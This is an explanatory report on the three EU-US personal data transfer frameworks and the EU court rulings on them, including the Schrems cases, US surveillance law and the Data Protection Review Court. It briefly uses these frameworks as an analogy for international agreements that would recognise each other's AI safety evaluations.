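# EU-US data agreements and the durability of international AI accords

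## What are the EU-US data agreements, and why compare them with AI accords?

The EU-US data agreements are three successive arrangements that let companies send personal data from the European Union to the United States: Safe Harbor (2000), Privacy Shield (2016) and the Data Privacy Framework (2023). Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a customer's email address or a patient's diagnosis. The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, declared the first two arrangements invalid in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems. The third remains in force while the court considers an appeal against it.

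None of the three agreements is about AI, but they are relevant to AI policy because they form a long record of one government relying on another's agencies. Governments that want to share the work of testing AI models would have to rely on each other's agencies too.

### Why EU law restricts data exports

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right. A company could get round that right by moving the data to a country with weaker rules, so EU law sets conditions on exports. In *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Max Noll treats such conditions as a measure of how much a democracy trusts another country's commitment to fundamental rights and the rule of law. More obstacles mean less trust, and by this measure, Noll writes, the EU mistrusts the rest of the world by default.

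The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which took effect in October 1998, required member states to allow transfers of personal data only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection. The United States had no general privacy law. In a text annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000* (2000), the US Department of Commerce described the American approach as sectoral, with a mix of legislation, regulation and self-regulation. The two sides agreed on a workaround, which all three arrangements use. Commerce wrote a set of privacy principles, American companies volunteered to follow them, and the Commission, the EU's executive, found protection adequate only for data sent to those companies.

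The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in 2018 and kept the rule in its Article 45.

### A decision by one side

An adequacy decision is a European Commission decision that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for European companies to send data there without further authorisation. Without one, a company must use another legal route, such as standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved contract terms that the sender and recipient sign. Noll calls adequacy by far the simplest and broadest basis for transfers.

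Another country's data protection counts as adequate if it is essentially equivalent to the EU's, a standard the Court of Justice set in its 2015 judgment on Safe Harbor. The protection must match the EU's in substance but need not be identical. According to the European Commission's 2023 summary of the judgment, the other country may use different means from the EU's if they prove effective in practice. The Commission must examine both the country's rules for companies and what its public authorities, including intelligence agencies, may do with the data once it arrives.

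The two sides negotiated these agreements, but none of them is a treaty. The current one exists in EU law as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795 of 10 July 2023* (2023), which is addressed to the EU's member states. Its annexes contain the American side of the agreement, including privacy principles issued by the Commerce Department, commitments from Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Transportation, and assurances from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2000 decision had the same structure, with letters from the FTC and the Department of Transportation attached.

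This form leaves each side free to act alone. The Commission must monitor American law and practice, and it may suspend, amend or repeal its decision if protection weakens or if a lack of US cooperation prevents it from judging whether it has. The United States can change the laws and agencies that the annexes describe. The Commission can also act despite objections from the European Parliament. In 2000 Parliament asked for improvements to Safe Harbor before it was approved, but the Commission went ahead, reasoning that Parliament had not shown that the decision would exceed the Commission's powers. In 2023 it again acted against Parliament's non-binding advice.

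| Arrangement | Adopted | Ended | Lifespan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015 | 15 years 2 months | Court of Justice declared it invalid |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 | 4 years | Court of Justice declared it invalid |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | In force | 3 years 4 months by December 2026 | General Court upheld it on 3 September 2025; appeal pending; more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 |

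The General Court, the lower EU court, hears most direct actions by individuals against EU acts. In both judgments against the earlier arrangements, the Court of Justice objected chiefly to American intelligence agencies' access to the data. The EU adopted Privacy Shield nine months after the Court of Justice invalidated Safe Harbor, and adopted its successor almost three years after the court invalidated Privacy Shield. In those gaps, companies had to rely on the other legal routes.

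### How one transfer works

Suppose a hotel group in Lisbon wants to store its guests' messages with an American cloud company. It first checks whether the company is on a public list that the Department of Commerce keeps.

To get on the list, the company certifies itself. Self-certification means that a company publicly declares that it follows the privacy principles and submits that declaration to Commerce, with no outside inspection beforehand. Under the recitals of the 2023 decision (its numbered explanatory paragraphs, which EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, reproduces), the company must also:

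- publish its privacy policy
- describe the data it will receive and the purposes it will use them for
- name an independent body that will hear complaints
- choose how it will verify its own compliance, by self-assessment or by outside review.

Commerce checks that a company's application is complete before adding it to the list, and the company must renew every year. Safe Harbor was looser, because its benefits began on the day the company notified Commerce. Joining is voluntary, but companies that join must comply. Only companies under the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation can take part, which leaves out most banks and insurers. In 2015, the Court of Justice accepted that self-certification can, in principle, give adequate protection.

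The hotel may now send the messages, but the GDPR still governs what the hotel does with them. The cloud company may pass them to someone else only under a contract that requires the same level of protection.

If a guest has told the hotel about a medical condition, the principles require the cloud company to get her express consent before using this sensitive data to target advertising. If it doesn't, she can complain to the company, which has 45 days to respond, or go free of charge to the independent body it named. She can also turn to her national data protection authority, Commerce or the FTC. If none of them resolves the matter, she can generally demand binding arbitration. The arbitrators can order the company to put things right but cannot award her money.

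The FTC enforces the principles through Section 5 of the FTC Act, an ordinary American consumer law that forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promises to follow the principles and then does not has deceived the public, so its voluntary promise becomes enforceable. The FTC can seek a court order against the company, and civil penalties if the company breaks that order.

In practice, the FTC took action in only around 22 cases under Privacy Shield, some of them against companies that falsely claimed to participate. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein, the framework's director at Commerce, as saying that a company would have to fail at every earlier step before a complaint reached the FTC. The low count could mean either that Privacy Shield worked well or that it rarely detected violations.

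### Where intelligence agencies come in

The guest's messages may also interest the US government, which can reach them in two main ways.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies can compel American communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages without individual warrants. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court the categories of intelligence they want and the procedures they will follow. The court approves these but not each target. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) then choose foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and collect their communications using "selectors" such as email addresses or telephone numbers. Key words and personal names do not qualify as selectors. If the NSA selects someone's email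 address, the company that handles their messages must help, and that person will probably never know. According to Michigan Public (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year in this way.

Executive Order 12333, a standing order first issued in 1981, lets agencies collect intelligence outside the United States, including data crossing the Atlantic before it reaches the cloud company. Agencies may also collect in bulk under the order, without first choosing a target, which they may not do inside the United States. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, limits collection under both authorities and gives Europeans a way to complain.

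These powers change over time. Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it by its expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Surveillance continued because court orders issued before the repeal remain valid until they expire. Collection under those orders must end on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), which also reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before then.

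### The parallel with AI

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. For instance, evaluators might check whether a model will help a user break into a computer network. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and some institutes have run tests together. A mutual recognition agreement would go further, with each side accepting tests, inspections or certificates from the other's bodies instead of repeating them. Governments already have such agreements for some manufactured products.

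If Britain accepted an American evaluation of a model in place of its own, British officials would be relying on the American testers to have enough access to the model, to be competent, and to be free to report a bad result, none of which Britain would control. The Commission is in much the same position when it relies on Commerce to police the list and on the FTC to punish broken promises. But in the data arrangements only the EU judges the other side, whereas under mutual recognition each side would have to trust the other.

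Relying on another country's institutions is risky because they can change for domestic reasons. In 2023 the Commission based its finding partly on the FTC's independence, noting that a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that a president needs no such cause. The case concerned presidential power and did not involve European data. What makes an arrangement last when each side must trust the other's domestic institutions?

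### Three meanings of "durable"

The answer depends on what lasting means, and the data agreements give reason to separate three senses of it.

An arrangement can be durable in that it stays legally valid. Courts decide this, and they may judge it by past circumstances. When the General Court upheld the Data Privacy Framework in 2025, it considered only the law and facts of July 2023, as the law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* points out. The ruling left open whether later American changes have undermined the framework.

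Political durability means that governments keep and defend what they agreed. The EU-US agreements have done much better on this measure than the table suggests. Neither side abandoned Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, and after each defeat in court they negotiated a replacement. In November 2026 US and Commission officials were still publicly defending the third framework, though the Commission's representative, Louisa Klingvall, said the effects of the Supreme Court ruling were under "ongoing assessment".

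It is harder to tell whether an arrangement works in practice, meaning that the agencies do what the documents promise and people get the protection described. The number of participants is weak evidence. More than 3,700 companies have joined the current framework because it gives them a legal basis for their data transfers, which they would want whether or not anyone checked their compliance. Better evidence would be what Commerce finds in its spot checks and what happens when people complain.

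An agreement can be durable in one of these ways but not the others. Safe Harbor was politically secure for fifteen years and turned out to be legally invalid. Many AI accords are non-binding memoranda or joint statements that create political expectations but no legal duties, so a court would have little to strike down. However, a new government can drop such a memorandum without breaking any law, or leave it in place for years while neither country's institute acts on the other's test results.

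## Why did the EU's top court strike down the first two frameworks?

The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield because neither gave Europeans enough protection against US intelligence agencies. Both set rules for the companies that received the data, but in the court's view neither showed that US law limited government access to that data as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires, or that Europeans could challenge such access in court.

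The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), known as Schrems I, mainly because the Commission had approved it without establishing that American law gave adequate protection. It struck down Privacy Shield in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II. The Commission had examined American law at length before approving Privacy Shield, but the court disagreed with its conclusion that the protection was adequate.

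### Safe Harbor bound companies but not the government

Safe Harbor's privacy principles applied only to the companies that joined, and US public authorities did not have to follow them.

American law could also override the principles. A company could depart from them as far as national security, the public interest or law enforcement required, or where a statute, regulation or court ruling imposed a conflicting duty or explicitly authorised the departure. The Commerce Department gave an example in a memorandum attached to the decision. If a statute allowed doctors to send medical records to health officials without patients' consent, a doctor in Safe Harbor could do so, but could not send the same records to a drug company's laboratory.

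These exceptions covered any laws the United States passed later. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008, eight years after the Commission approved Safe Harbor. A company that handed over a European's messages under the new law still complied with the principles.

### Why it lasted fifteen years

For most of the time Safe Harbor was in force, few people outside government knew enough about American surveillance to base a legal case on it. Early criticism was about how companies handled data. When the European Parliament asked for improvements in 2000, it wanted better remedies for people whose data a company had misused, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The Commission published assessments in 2002 and 2004 and left the arrangement in place.

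National regulators could do little. Each EU state has a data protection authority, an independent regulator that handles complaints about personal data. The 2000 decision let these authorities suspend transfers to a Safe Harbor company in only two situations:

- an American enforcement body, or the independent body that heard complaints about the company, had already found a violation
- a violation was substantially likely, American enforcers seemed unlikely to deal with it in time, waiting would create an imminent risk of grave harm, and the regulator had made reasonable efforts to notify the company.

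Both situations involve a company breaking the principles, so a regulator who thought the problem was American surveillance law could not use this power.

The law was also less demanding at first. The Charter became legally binding only in December 2009, and the Court of Justice set out its strict test for mass collection of communications data in April 2014, in Digital Rights Ireland. A challenge to Safe Harbor in 2005 would have had much less law to rely on.

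### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed secret documents about the agency's surveillance. They described PRISM, a programme under Section 702 that requires internet companies to give the NSA all communications to and from the selectors it has chosen.

The Commission and the US government set up a working group to examine the programmes, and in November 2013 the Commission published its findings:

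- Safe Harbor had 3,246 members, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo.
- Every company involved in PRISM appeared to be a member, so Safe Harbor had become one of the routes by which European data reached US intelligence agencies.
- A significant number of members did not fully follow the principles.
- Safeguards in American law mostly protected US citizens and residents. Neither Europeans nor Americans could find out what the programmes had collected about them, have it corrected or erased, or challenge the collection.

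The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was. But it thought revoking its decision approving the arrangement would hurt member companies on both sides of the Atlantic, so it opened talks with the US government. The decision was still in force when the court ruled 22 months later, and by then the Commission had published much of the evidence against Safe Harbor.

### Schrems I, step by step

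Schrems complained to the Irish data protection regulator in June 2013, asking it to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, saying that he had no evidence the NSA had looked at his data and that the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

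**Regulators must examine complaints.** An adequacy decision binds every EU state and its regulators until the Court of Justice invalidates it, so a regulator cannot block transfers because it thinks the Commission was wrong. But the Court held that people can still complain, and that the regulator must examine each complaint carefully and independently. If the complaint convinces the regulator, it must be able to take the matter to a national court. If the regulator rejects it, the complainant can go to court instead. A national court that also doubts the decision's validity must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

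The court struck down the first two frameworks because the Charter itself guarantees independent supervision of personal data, and the Commission cannot take that guarantee away. An adequacy decision therefore gives companies legal certainty only until someone successfully challenges it.

The 1995 Directive did not define "adequate" protection, and the court interpreted it as protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. It reasoned that a weaker standard would let companies escape EU law by moving data abroad. It also held that the Commission must check periodically, and whenever evidence raises a doubt, that its finding of adequacy is still justified. Because transfers affect so many people's rights, the court gave the Commission little discretion and said judges should review its decisions strictly. Judges must also take account of events after the Commission adopted its decision, so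 an arrangement can lose its legal basis without anyone changing its text.

**Safe Harbor did not limit US government access to personal data.** Its principles did not bind US authorities, and companies had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had made no finding on whether US rules limited surveillance or whether there was any legal remedy against it. The FTC and the private complaints bodies could act only on what companies did, so the hotel guest in Lisbon could complain if the cloud company used her diagnosis for advertising, but had nowhere to complain if the NSA read her messages.

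**The Charter prohibits generalised access to personal data and requires legal remedies.** Under EU law, limits on privacy must go no further than strictly necessary. The court said that a law fails this test if it allows authorities to store everyone's transferred data without distinction and sets no objective criteria for access to it.

The court went further and held that a law compromises the essence of the right to private life if it gives authorities generalised access to the content of communications. It also held that a law fails to respect the essence of the right to effective judicial protection if it gives people no legal way to see, correct or erase data about them. The Charter lets governments limit a right when the limit is proportionate, but every limit must respect the right's essence. A government therefore cannot justify a law that fails this requirement by showing that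 the law serves an important aim.

The court described the kinds of law that the Charter forbids and cited the Commission's 2013 findings, but it did not analyse Section 702 or quite say that American law was of a forbidden kind. It invalidated the decision on a narrower ground, because the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact "ensures" adequate protection through its domestic law or international commitments, as the Directive required. The court therefore saw no need to examine the content of the privacy principles.

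The court also found that the Commission had exceeded its powers by restricting when national regulators could act. It could not separate these two parts from the rest, so it struck down the whole decision.

### What Privacy Shield added

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12.7.2016 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2016) supplied much of what the 2000 decision had lacked. It assessed, in almost seventy recitals, how US authorities could obtain the data and what limits they faced. Its annexes included letters from the Secretary of State, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department. The European Commission (2016) also announced a last-resort arbitration mechanism and an annual joint review with the Commerce Department, which would involve US intelligence experts and European data protection authorities.

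The Commission's assessment of surveillance relied heavily on Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which President Obama had issued in January 2014, about seven months after the Snowden disclosures. The directive required intelligence agencies to make their collection "as tailored as feasible" and covered foreigners as well as Americans. It still allowed bulk collection where agencies could not use an identifier linked to a specific target. The Commission admitted that the directive did not use EU legal terms, but thought it captured the essence of necessity and proportionality. The Commission added that the directive bound all the agencies and stayed in force when a new president took office.

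The State Department ombudsperson was the main new remedy. The Commission had accepted that Europeans had only patchy remedies in American courts. They could sue for damages over some unlawful surveillance, but a court would dismiss the case unless they could show "standing", meaning that the surveillance had affected them personally. That was hard to show because people rarely learn that an agency has collected their messages. At least some of the agencies' powers, including those under Executive Order 12333, fell outside these remedies.

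The ombudsperson was supposed to fill that gap. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, gave the job to a senior State Department official who was independent of the intelligence agencies and reported directly to him. A European could ask this official to investigate suspected surveillance, and the official would work with the bodies that already oversaw the agencies. If one of those bodies found a violation, the agency had to correct it before the ombudsperson could confirm the correction to the complainant.

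Privacy Shield kept Safe Harbor's exception for national security, the public interest and law enforcement. In the following years, the Commerce Department and the FTC checked companies more actively, but the court did not base its 2020 judgment on how companies behaved.

### Schrems II, step by step

After Schrems I, Facebook explained that it transferred much of its data under standard contractual clauses, so Schrems rewrote his complaint to cover them. Privacy Shield entered the case because the Commission adopted it during the litigation.

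The Court of Justice first had to decide whether EU law applied, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the foreign agencies were collecting data for national security. It held that the national security exception covers only the EU's own member states. A transfer between two companies for commercial purposes falls under the GDPR, even if a foreign government may later use the data. The GDPR also expressly requires the Commission to consider a country's national security laws.

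**American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary.** The EU court required any law allowing an interference with privacy to define the limits of that interference itself, with clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards. Section 702 failed this test because it set no limits on the surveillance power and gave no guarantees to foreigners who might be targeted, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not check individual targets.

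Executive Order 12333 raised a similar problem. No judge reviewed the NSA's collection from undersea cables, and the court found that PPD-28 did not define the scope of bulk collection clearly enough.

The judges took their description of these powers from the Commission's decision and from the Irish High Court, which had heard evidence in proceedings where the US government took part. They objected to what the law allowed and did not conduct their own inquiry into how the NSA behaved.

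**Europeans had no rights they could enforce in court.** When the judges asked, the US government accepted that PPD-28 gave individuals no such rights. Executive Order 12333 gave them none either. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether people have "effective and enforceable" rights, so this would have been a serious defect even if the agencies had followed PPD-28.

**The ombudsperson was no substitute for a court.** Article 47 of the Charter entitles people to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson, who worked inside the State Department, and the Commission's decision included no protection against dismissal. The court concluded that this undermined the ombudsperson's independence from the executive.

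The ombudsperson also had no power to bind the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation, but the court found that this political commitment came with no legal safeguard a complainant could rely on. The guest in Lisbon could have written to the ombudsperson and received an assurance, but she could not have taken the matter to a judge. The US later responded to these objections by creating the Data Protection Review Court, which hears such complaints under the third framework.

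**Privacy Shield ended on the day of the judgment, 16 July 2020, with no grace period.** The court can keep an invalid EU act in force for a time to avoid a legal vacuum, but it declined to because the GDPR already sets out when companies may transfer data without an adequacy decision, for instance when a person has given explicit consent or a contract with them requires the transfer. Those exceptions suit a traveller booking a hotel in New York much better than a social network that continuously sends its users' data to America.

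### Why standard contractual clauses survived

Standard contractual clauses looked vulnerable to the same objection, because a contract between two companies cannot bind the NSA. The Irish regulator had provisionally concluded that the clauses could not fix the defects in American law.

The court upheld the Commission's decision approving the clauses because they contained workable ways to protect the data and to stop a transfer when protection failed. The clauses apply to transfers to any country without an adequacy decision, and the Commission makes no finding about any country's law when it approves them. An adequacy decision, by contrast, is a finding about one country, so it is invalid if that country's law does not protect data well enough.

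The court thought that they did, and described how the two companies must use them:

1. Before any transfer, they check whether the law of the receiving country allows the recipient to keep its promises.
2. If the clauses alone are not enough, the sender adds further safeguards.
3. If the recipient can no longer comply, it must tell the sender, who must suspend the transfer or end the contract.
4. Where the law of the receiving country prevents compliance, the recipient returns or destroys the data it already has.

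When a transfer relies on standard contractual clauses, the regulator must suspend it if the clauses cannot be honoured in the foreign country, nothing else can protect the data, and the companies have not suspended it themselves. But the regulator may not suspend a transfer made under an adequacy decision on the ground that the country's law is inadequate.

The ruling kept the legal route open but made each company responsible for assessing American surveillance law, which the Commission had done once for everybody under Privacy Shield. A hotel group in Lisbon, for example, now had to make its own assessment and risked a penalty if it got the answer wrong. Because the court had just held that Section 702 lacked adequate limits, a company sending data to an American provider subject to that law had to explain why its own transfer was different.

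### The fine on Meta

The most prominent test involved Meta, Facebook's parent company. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) announced that Meta's Irish subsidiary had broken the GDPR by continuing to send European users' data to the United States after Schrems II. Meta had used the updated contractual clauses that the European Commission issued in 2021 and had added its own safeguards, but the regulator found that these did not address the risks the court had identified.

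Ireland's Data Protection Commission ordered Meta to suspend future transfers within five months and gave it six months to stop unlawfully storing or otherwise processing the data it had already transferred. It also fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine at the time.

The Irish regulator had not wanted to fine Meta because it thought that suspending the transfers was enough and that further penalties would be disproportionate. All 47 of the other European authorities involved agreed that Meta had broken the law and should suspend the transfers, but four of them insisted on a fine as well. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the regulators together and can settle disagreements between them. It sided with the four. In the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), the board's chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the infringement very serious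 because the transfers were "systematic, repetitive and continuous" and involved a massive volume of data.

Meta called the fine "unjustified" and said it would appeal, as ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine* (2023) reported. Its complaint was reasonable, since it had used clauses the Commission had approved and its own added safeguards could not change American law. But Schrems II had already required companies to stop a transfer when no safeguard is enough.

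Meta had until 12 October 2023 to stop transferring data from the EU to the US, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine*. The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework three months earlier, on 10 July, giving American companies a new legal basis for transfers.

Meta's challenge to the fine moved slowly. The company asked the General Court to annul the EDPB's decision, but it was unclear whether companies could challenge the board directly. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about WhatsApp that they can. Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, expected Meta's case to proceed as a result. Long appeals are normal for fines of this size. Business Recorder reported that the Irish regulator had fined large technology companies more than €4 billion since 2020 but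 had collected only €17.5 million of it.

In January 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission itself because the "sign in with Facebook" option on one of its websites had sent a visitor's data to the United States (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*).

### Did the court hold America to a double standard?

A common defence of the two arrangements is that Europe's own intelligence agencies would fail the same test. Germany, France and Sweden all let their agencies intercept some communications in bulk. Because the treaties leave national security to the member states, the Commission cannot examine those agencies and declare their safeguards inadequate, as it can with a foreign country's. On this view, the court compared what American law allowed with the privacy that the EU's Charter promises, and personal data may be no safer from intelligence agencies in France than in the United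 States.

The Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the right comparison was with EU law or with the national laws of member states, and whether national security practices should count. The court chose EU law. It reasoned that the validity of EU acts cannot depend on national law, including national constitutions, and that the GDPR aims to give people the same protection throughout the EU. It also declined to use the European Convention on Human Rights as the standard, because the EU has not joined it. Because the Convention binds European intelligence agencies, it was the one standard that would have applied to agencies on both sides.

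Defenders of the judgments reply that the court has been just as strict with Europe. In Digital Rights Ireland, it invalidated the EU's own Data Retention Directive because the directive had too few safeguards against access by national authorities, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-362/14, Schrems*. The court took much of its test in Schrems I from that ruling. In October 2020, less than three months after Schrems II, it also held that EU states may not make telecoms companies pass traffic and location data to intelligence agencies indiscriminately.

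This is a good answer to the charge that the court singled out America, but it does not remove the imbalance. EU data protection law generally does not apply when an EU state's agency taps a cable without requiring anything of a telecoms company, yet the same tapping by the NSA under Executive Order 12333 counts against an adequacy decision.

The imbalance gives American officials a fair political grievance, but it would not have saved Privacy Shield. The court was reviewing a decision by the Commission, which must comply with the Charter. If the Charter forbids the Commission to approve certain conditions abroad, the Commission cannot approve them just because similar conditions exist in some member states.

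### Defects of substance and defects of form

Some of the court's objections were to how the Commission had drafted its decision, and others were to American law itself. This difference determines who could fix the problem.

| Defect | Arrangement | Type | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding that American law ensures adequate protection | Safe Harbor | Form | Commission |
| Limits on national regulators' powers | Safe Harbor | Form | Commission |
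| Surveillance without clear limits | Privacy Shield | Substance | United States |
| No rights that Europeans can enforce in court | Privacy Shield | Substance | United States |
| Ombudsperson neither independent nor able to bind the agencies | Privacy Shield | Substance | United States |

Formally, the court struck down Safe Harbor because of the first two defects alone. In theory, the Commission could have fixed both by writing a better decision, and about nine months later it wrote a much fuller one. But the court had also set out what the Charter requires of surveillance laws, and describing American law more thoroughly could not make it meet those requirements. The main limit on surveillance that the Commission cited in 2016, PPD-28, was already in force when the court ruled on Safe Harbor. The new concession on surveillance was the ombudsperson.

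PPD-28 and the ombudsperson do not fit neatly into either category. The United States had promised to restrain its agencies and look into complaints. The court did not find that it had broken those promises, but objected that Europeans could not enforce them and that the government could dismiss at will the official who handled complaints against it. The court treated these as substantive defects because the Charter protects the right to go to an independent court as well as the right to privacy. The Commission could not supply that right by redrafting its decision, because only the United States could change the legal status of its promises.

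## What did the third framework change, and why has it survived so far?

The Data Privacy Framework changed the US government's promises far more than companies' promises, as Lawfare, an American publication on national security and law, points out. It added limits on signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals) and a body that can make binding rulings on Europeans' complaints about such interception. The Commission relied on both when it adopted its adequacy decision, Decision 2023/1795, in July 2023.

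The framework is still in force because the General Court accepted these changes in September 2025. But the court ruled only on the arguments the challenger had raised.

### New limits on the intelligence agencies

The limits come from *Executive Order 14086*, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022 in response to the Schrems II judgment. Its wording is close to the court's own.

Agencies may collect signals intelligence only if they determine it is necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority". The Director of National Intelligence draws up the priorities and presents them to the president after the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Director's office has assessed whether each one serves a permitted objective and takes account of people's privacy. If the Director disagrees with the officer, the president sees both views. Agencies must also consider less intrusive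 sources, such as diplomatic reports, and prefer them where feasible and appropriate.

Collection must also be proportionate. Agencies have to weigh the importance of the priority against the effect on the privacy of everyone concerned, whatever their nationality and wherever they live.

The order lists twelve legitimate objectives. Some are narrow, such as protecting against terrorism, espionage or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Others are broad, such as understanding the intentions of foreign governments and political organisations, or assessing threats from climate change, disease and "geographic rivalry". The twelfth is improving the agencies' ability to collect intelligence for the other eleven. The order also prohibits collecting intelligence to suppress dissent, to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity or religion, or to give American companies a commercial advantage.

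Bulk collection has stricter conditions. An agency may use it only if it cannot reasonably get the information by targeting particular people or accounts. It may use the results for only six objectives, all concerning security threats or serious crime. The president may add to either list, and the Director must publish any addition unless the president decides that publication would put national security at risk.

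The order does not ban any collection technique that Section 702 or Executive Order 12333 already allowed, but agencies must follow the new rules when they use one. The NSA, for example, had to justify using its existing methods.

### One complaint, from filing to reply

Suppose the hotel guest in Lisbon suspects that an American agency has read her messages. She complains to Portugal's data protection authority, which passes the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in Washington. Her complaint must say what data she reasonably believes went to the United States, how it got there, why she thinks someone broke American law, and what remedy she wants. It should also name the agencies she suspects, if she knows them. She does not need to prove that anyone collected her messages, a requirement that usually stops such cases in American courts.

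The officer investigates whether there was a "covered violation", which means a breach of American law that harmed the complainant's privacy. The agencies must supply the information needed. The relevant law includes the Constitution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the two executive orders and the agencies' own procedures, but not the GDPR or the Charter. The officer must apply it impartially while giving "appropriate deference" to the judgements of national security officials.

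If an analyst kept the guest's messages longer than the rules allowed, the officer can order the agency to delete them, and the agency must comply. The officer can also order an agency to stop collecting data, restrict access to it or recall intelligence reports that contain it.

The guest then receives a reply through the Portuguese authority. The order prescribes its wording: "the review either did not identify any covered violations" or the officer issued a determination requiring appropriate remediation. Every complainant receives this same reply, whether no agency ever collected their messages or the NSA has just had to delete them.

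She or an intelligence agency that disagrees with the officer can then apply to the Data Protection Review Court. Three judges hear the case with the help of a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who argues for the guest's interests but is not her lawyer. The guest may submit information but does not see the classified file. If the judges disagree with the officer, they substitute their own decision, which is final and binds the agencies. She then receives the same statement as before, except that it names the review court instead of the officer.

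The Commerce Department keeps a record of her complaint and must ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified anything about it. The first check is due by October 2027. She cannot find out whether she won until something is declassified.

The fixed reply makes sense, because if the answers varied, a foreign spy could file a complaint to learn whether the United States was watching. But outsiders can't tell from the replies how often the officer or the judges find a violation, so the replies don't show whether the system works.

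### Is the Data Protection Review Court independent?

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who said he used online services that send his data to the United States, asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the Commission's decision. Ireland and the United States intervened on the Commission's side. In its judgment of 3 September 2025, *Arrêt du Tribunal* (2025), the court rejected his arguments on their merits without deciding whether he had the right to sue.

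Latombe argued that the review court was part of the executive. It reviews decisions made by an official in the intelligence director's office. The Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting, among others, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is an executive agency. The Attorney General's regulation setting up the court rules out only "day-to-day" supervision of the judges, which might leave room for other kinds.

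The General Court thought that the officer's position did not matter, because the judges reconsider each case in full and can replace the officer's decision. It then examined the rules on the judges themselves:

- There are at least six, and they serve renewable four-year terms.
- They must be practising lawyers with experience in privacy and national security law, and at least half must have been judges before.
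- They cannot have worked for the executive in the two years before their appointment, or hold any other government post while they serve.
- Only the Attorney General can remove them, and only for reasons such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity.

On supervision, the General Court pointed out that the order also forbids the Attorney General and the agencies to interfere with the judges' work.

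The protection against dismissal improves on Privacy Shield, whose ombudsperson had none. However, it comes from an executive order, which a president can revoke. *EU-US Data Transfers*, the response from noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, criticised the judgment on this point, saying that only a presidential order, not a law, guarantees the review court's independence.

The General Court also described the oversight board's role as stronger than it is under the order. It followed the Commission's decision in saying that the board *must* check every year whether complaints are handled properly, and that the Attorney General and the agencies must carry out all its recommendations. Under the order, the board is only "encouraged" to conduct the review, and officials must "implement or otherwise address" what it recommends. The judgment treats the board, which Lawfare calls "shaky",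 as one more safeguard for the review court's independence. The difference therefore weakens the reasoning a little, although the reasoning rests mainly on the rules on appointment and dismissal.

### Does an executive order count as "law"?

Article 47 of the Charter entitles people to a tribunal "previously established by law". The Attorney General, not Congress, created the Data Protection Review Court, by regulation and on President Biden's instructions. Latombe argued that this alone disqualified the court.

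The Court of Justice's own case law gave him some support. In a 2022 Polish banking case, the court explained that the phrase is meant to stop the executive from organising the courts as it likes and to have the legislature regulate their organisation instead.

Under the General Court's reading of the requirement, judges should look beyond the formal status of the text that sets up a tribunal and ask whether that text guarantees enough independence, above all from the executive. Since the Commission only has to find American protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, the United States need not use a statute. The General Court added that the Court of Justice had accepted in Schrems II that a body outside the ordinary judiciary could give people effective protection.

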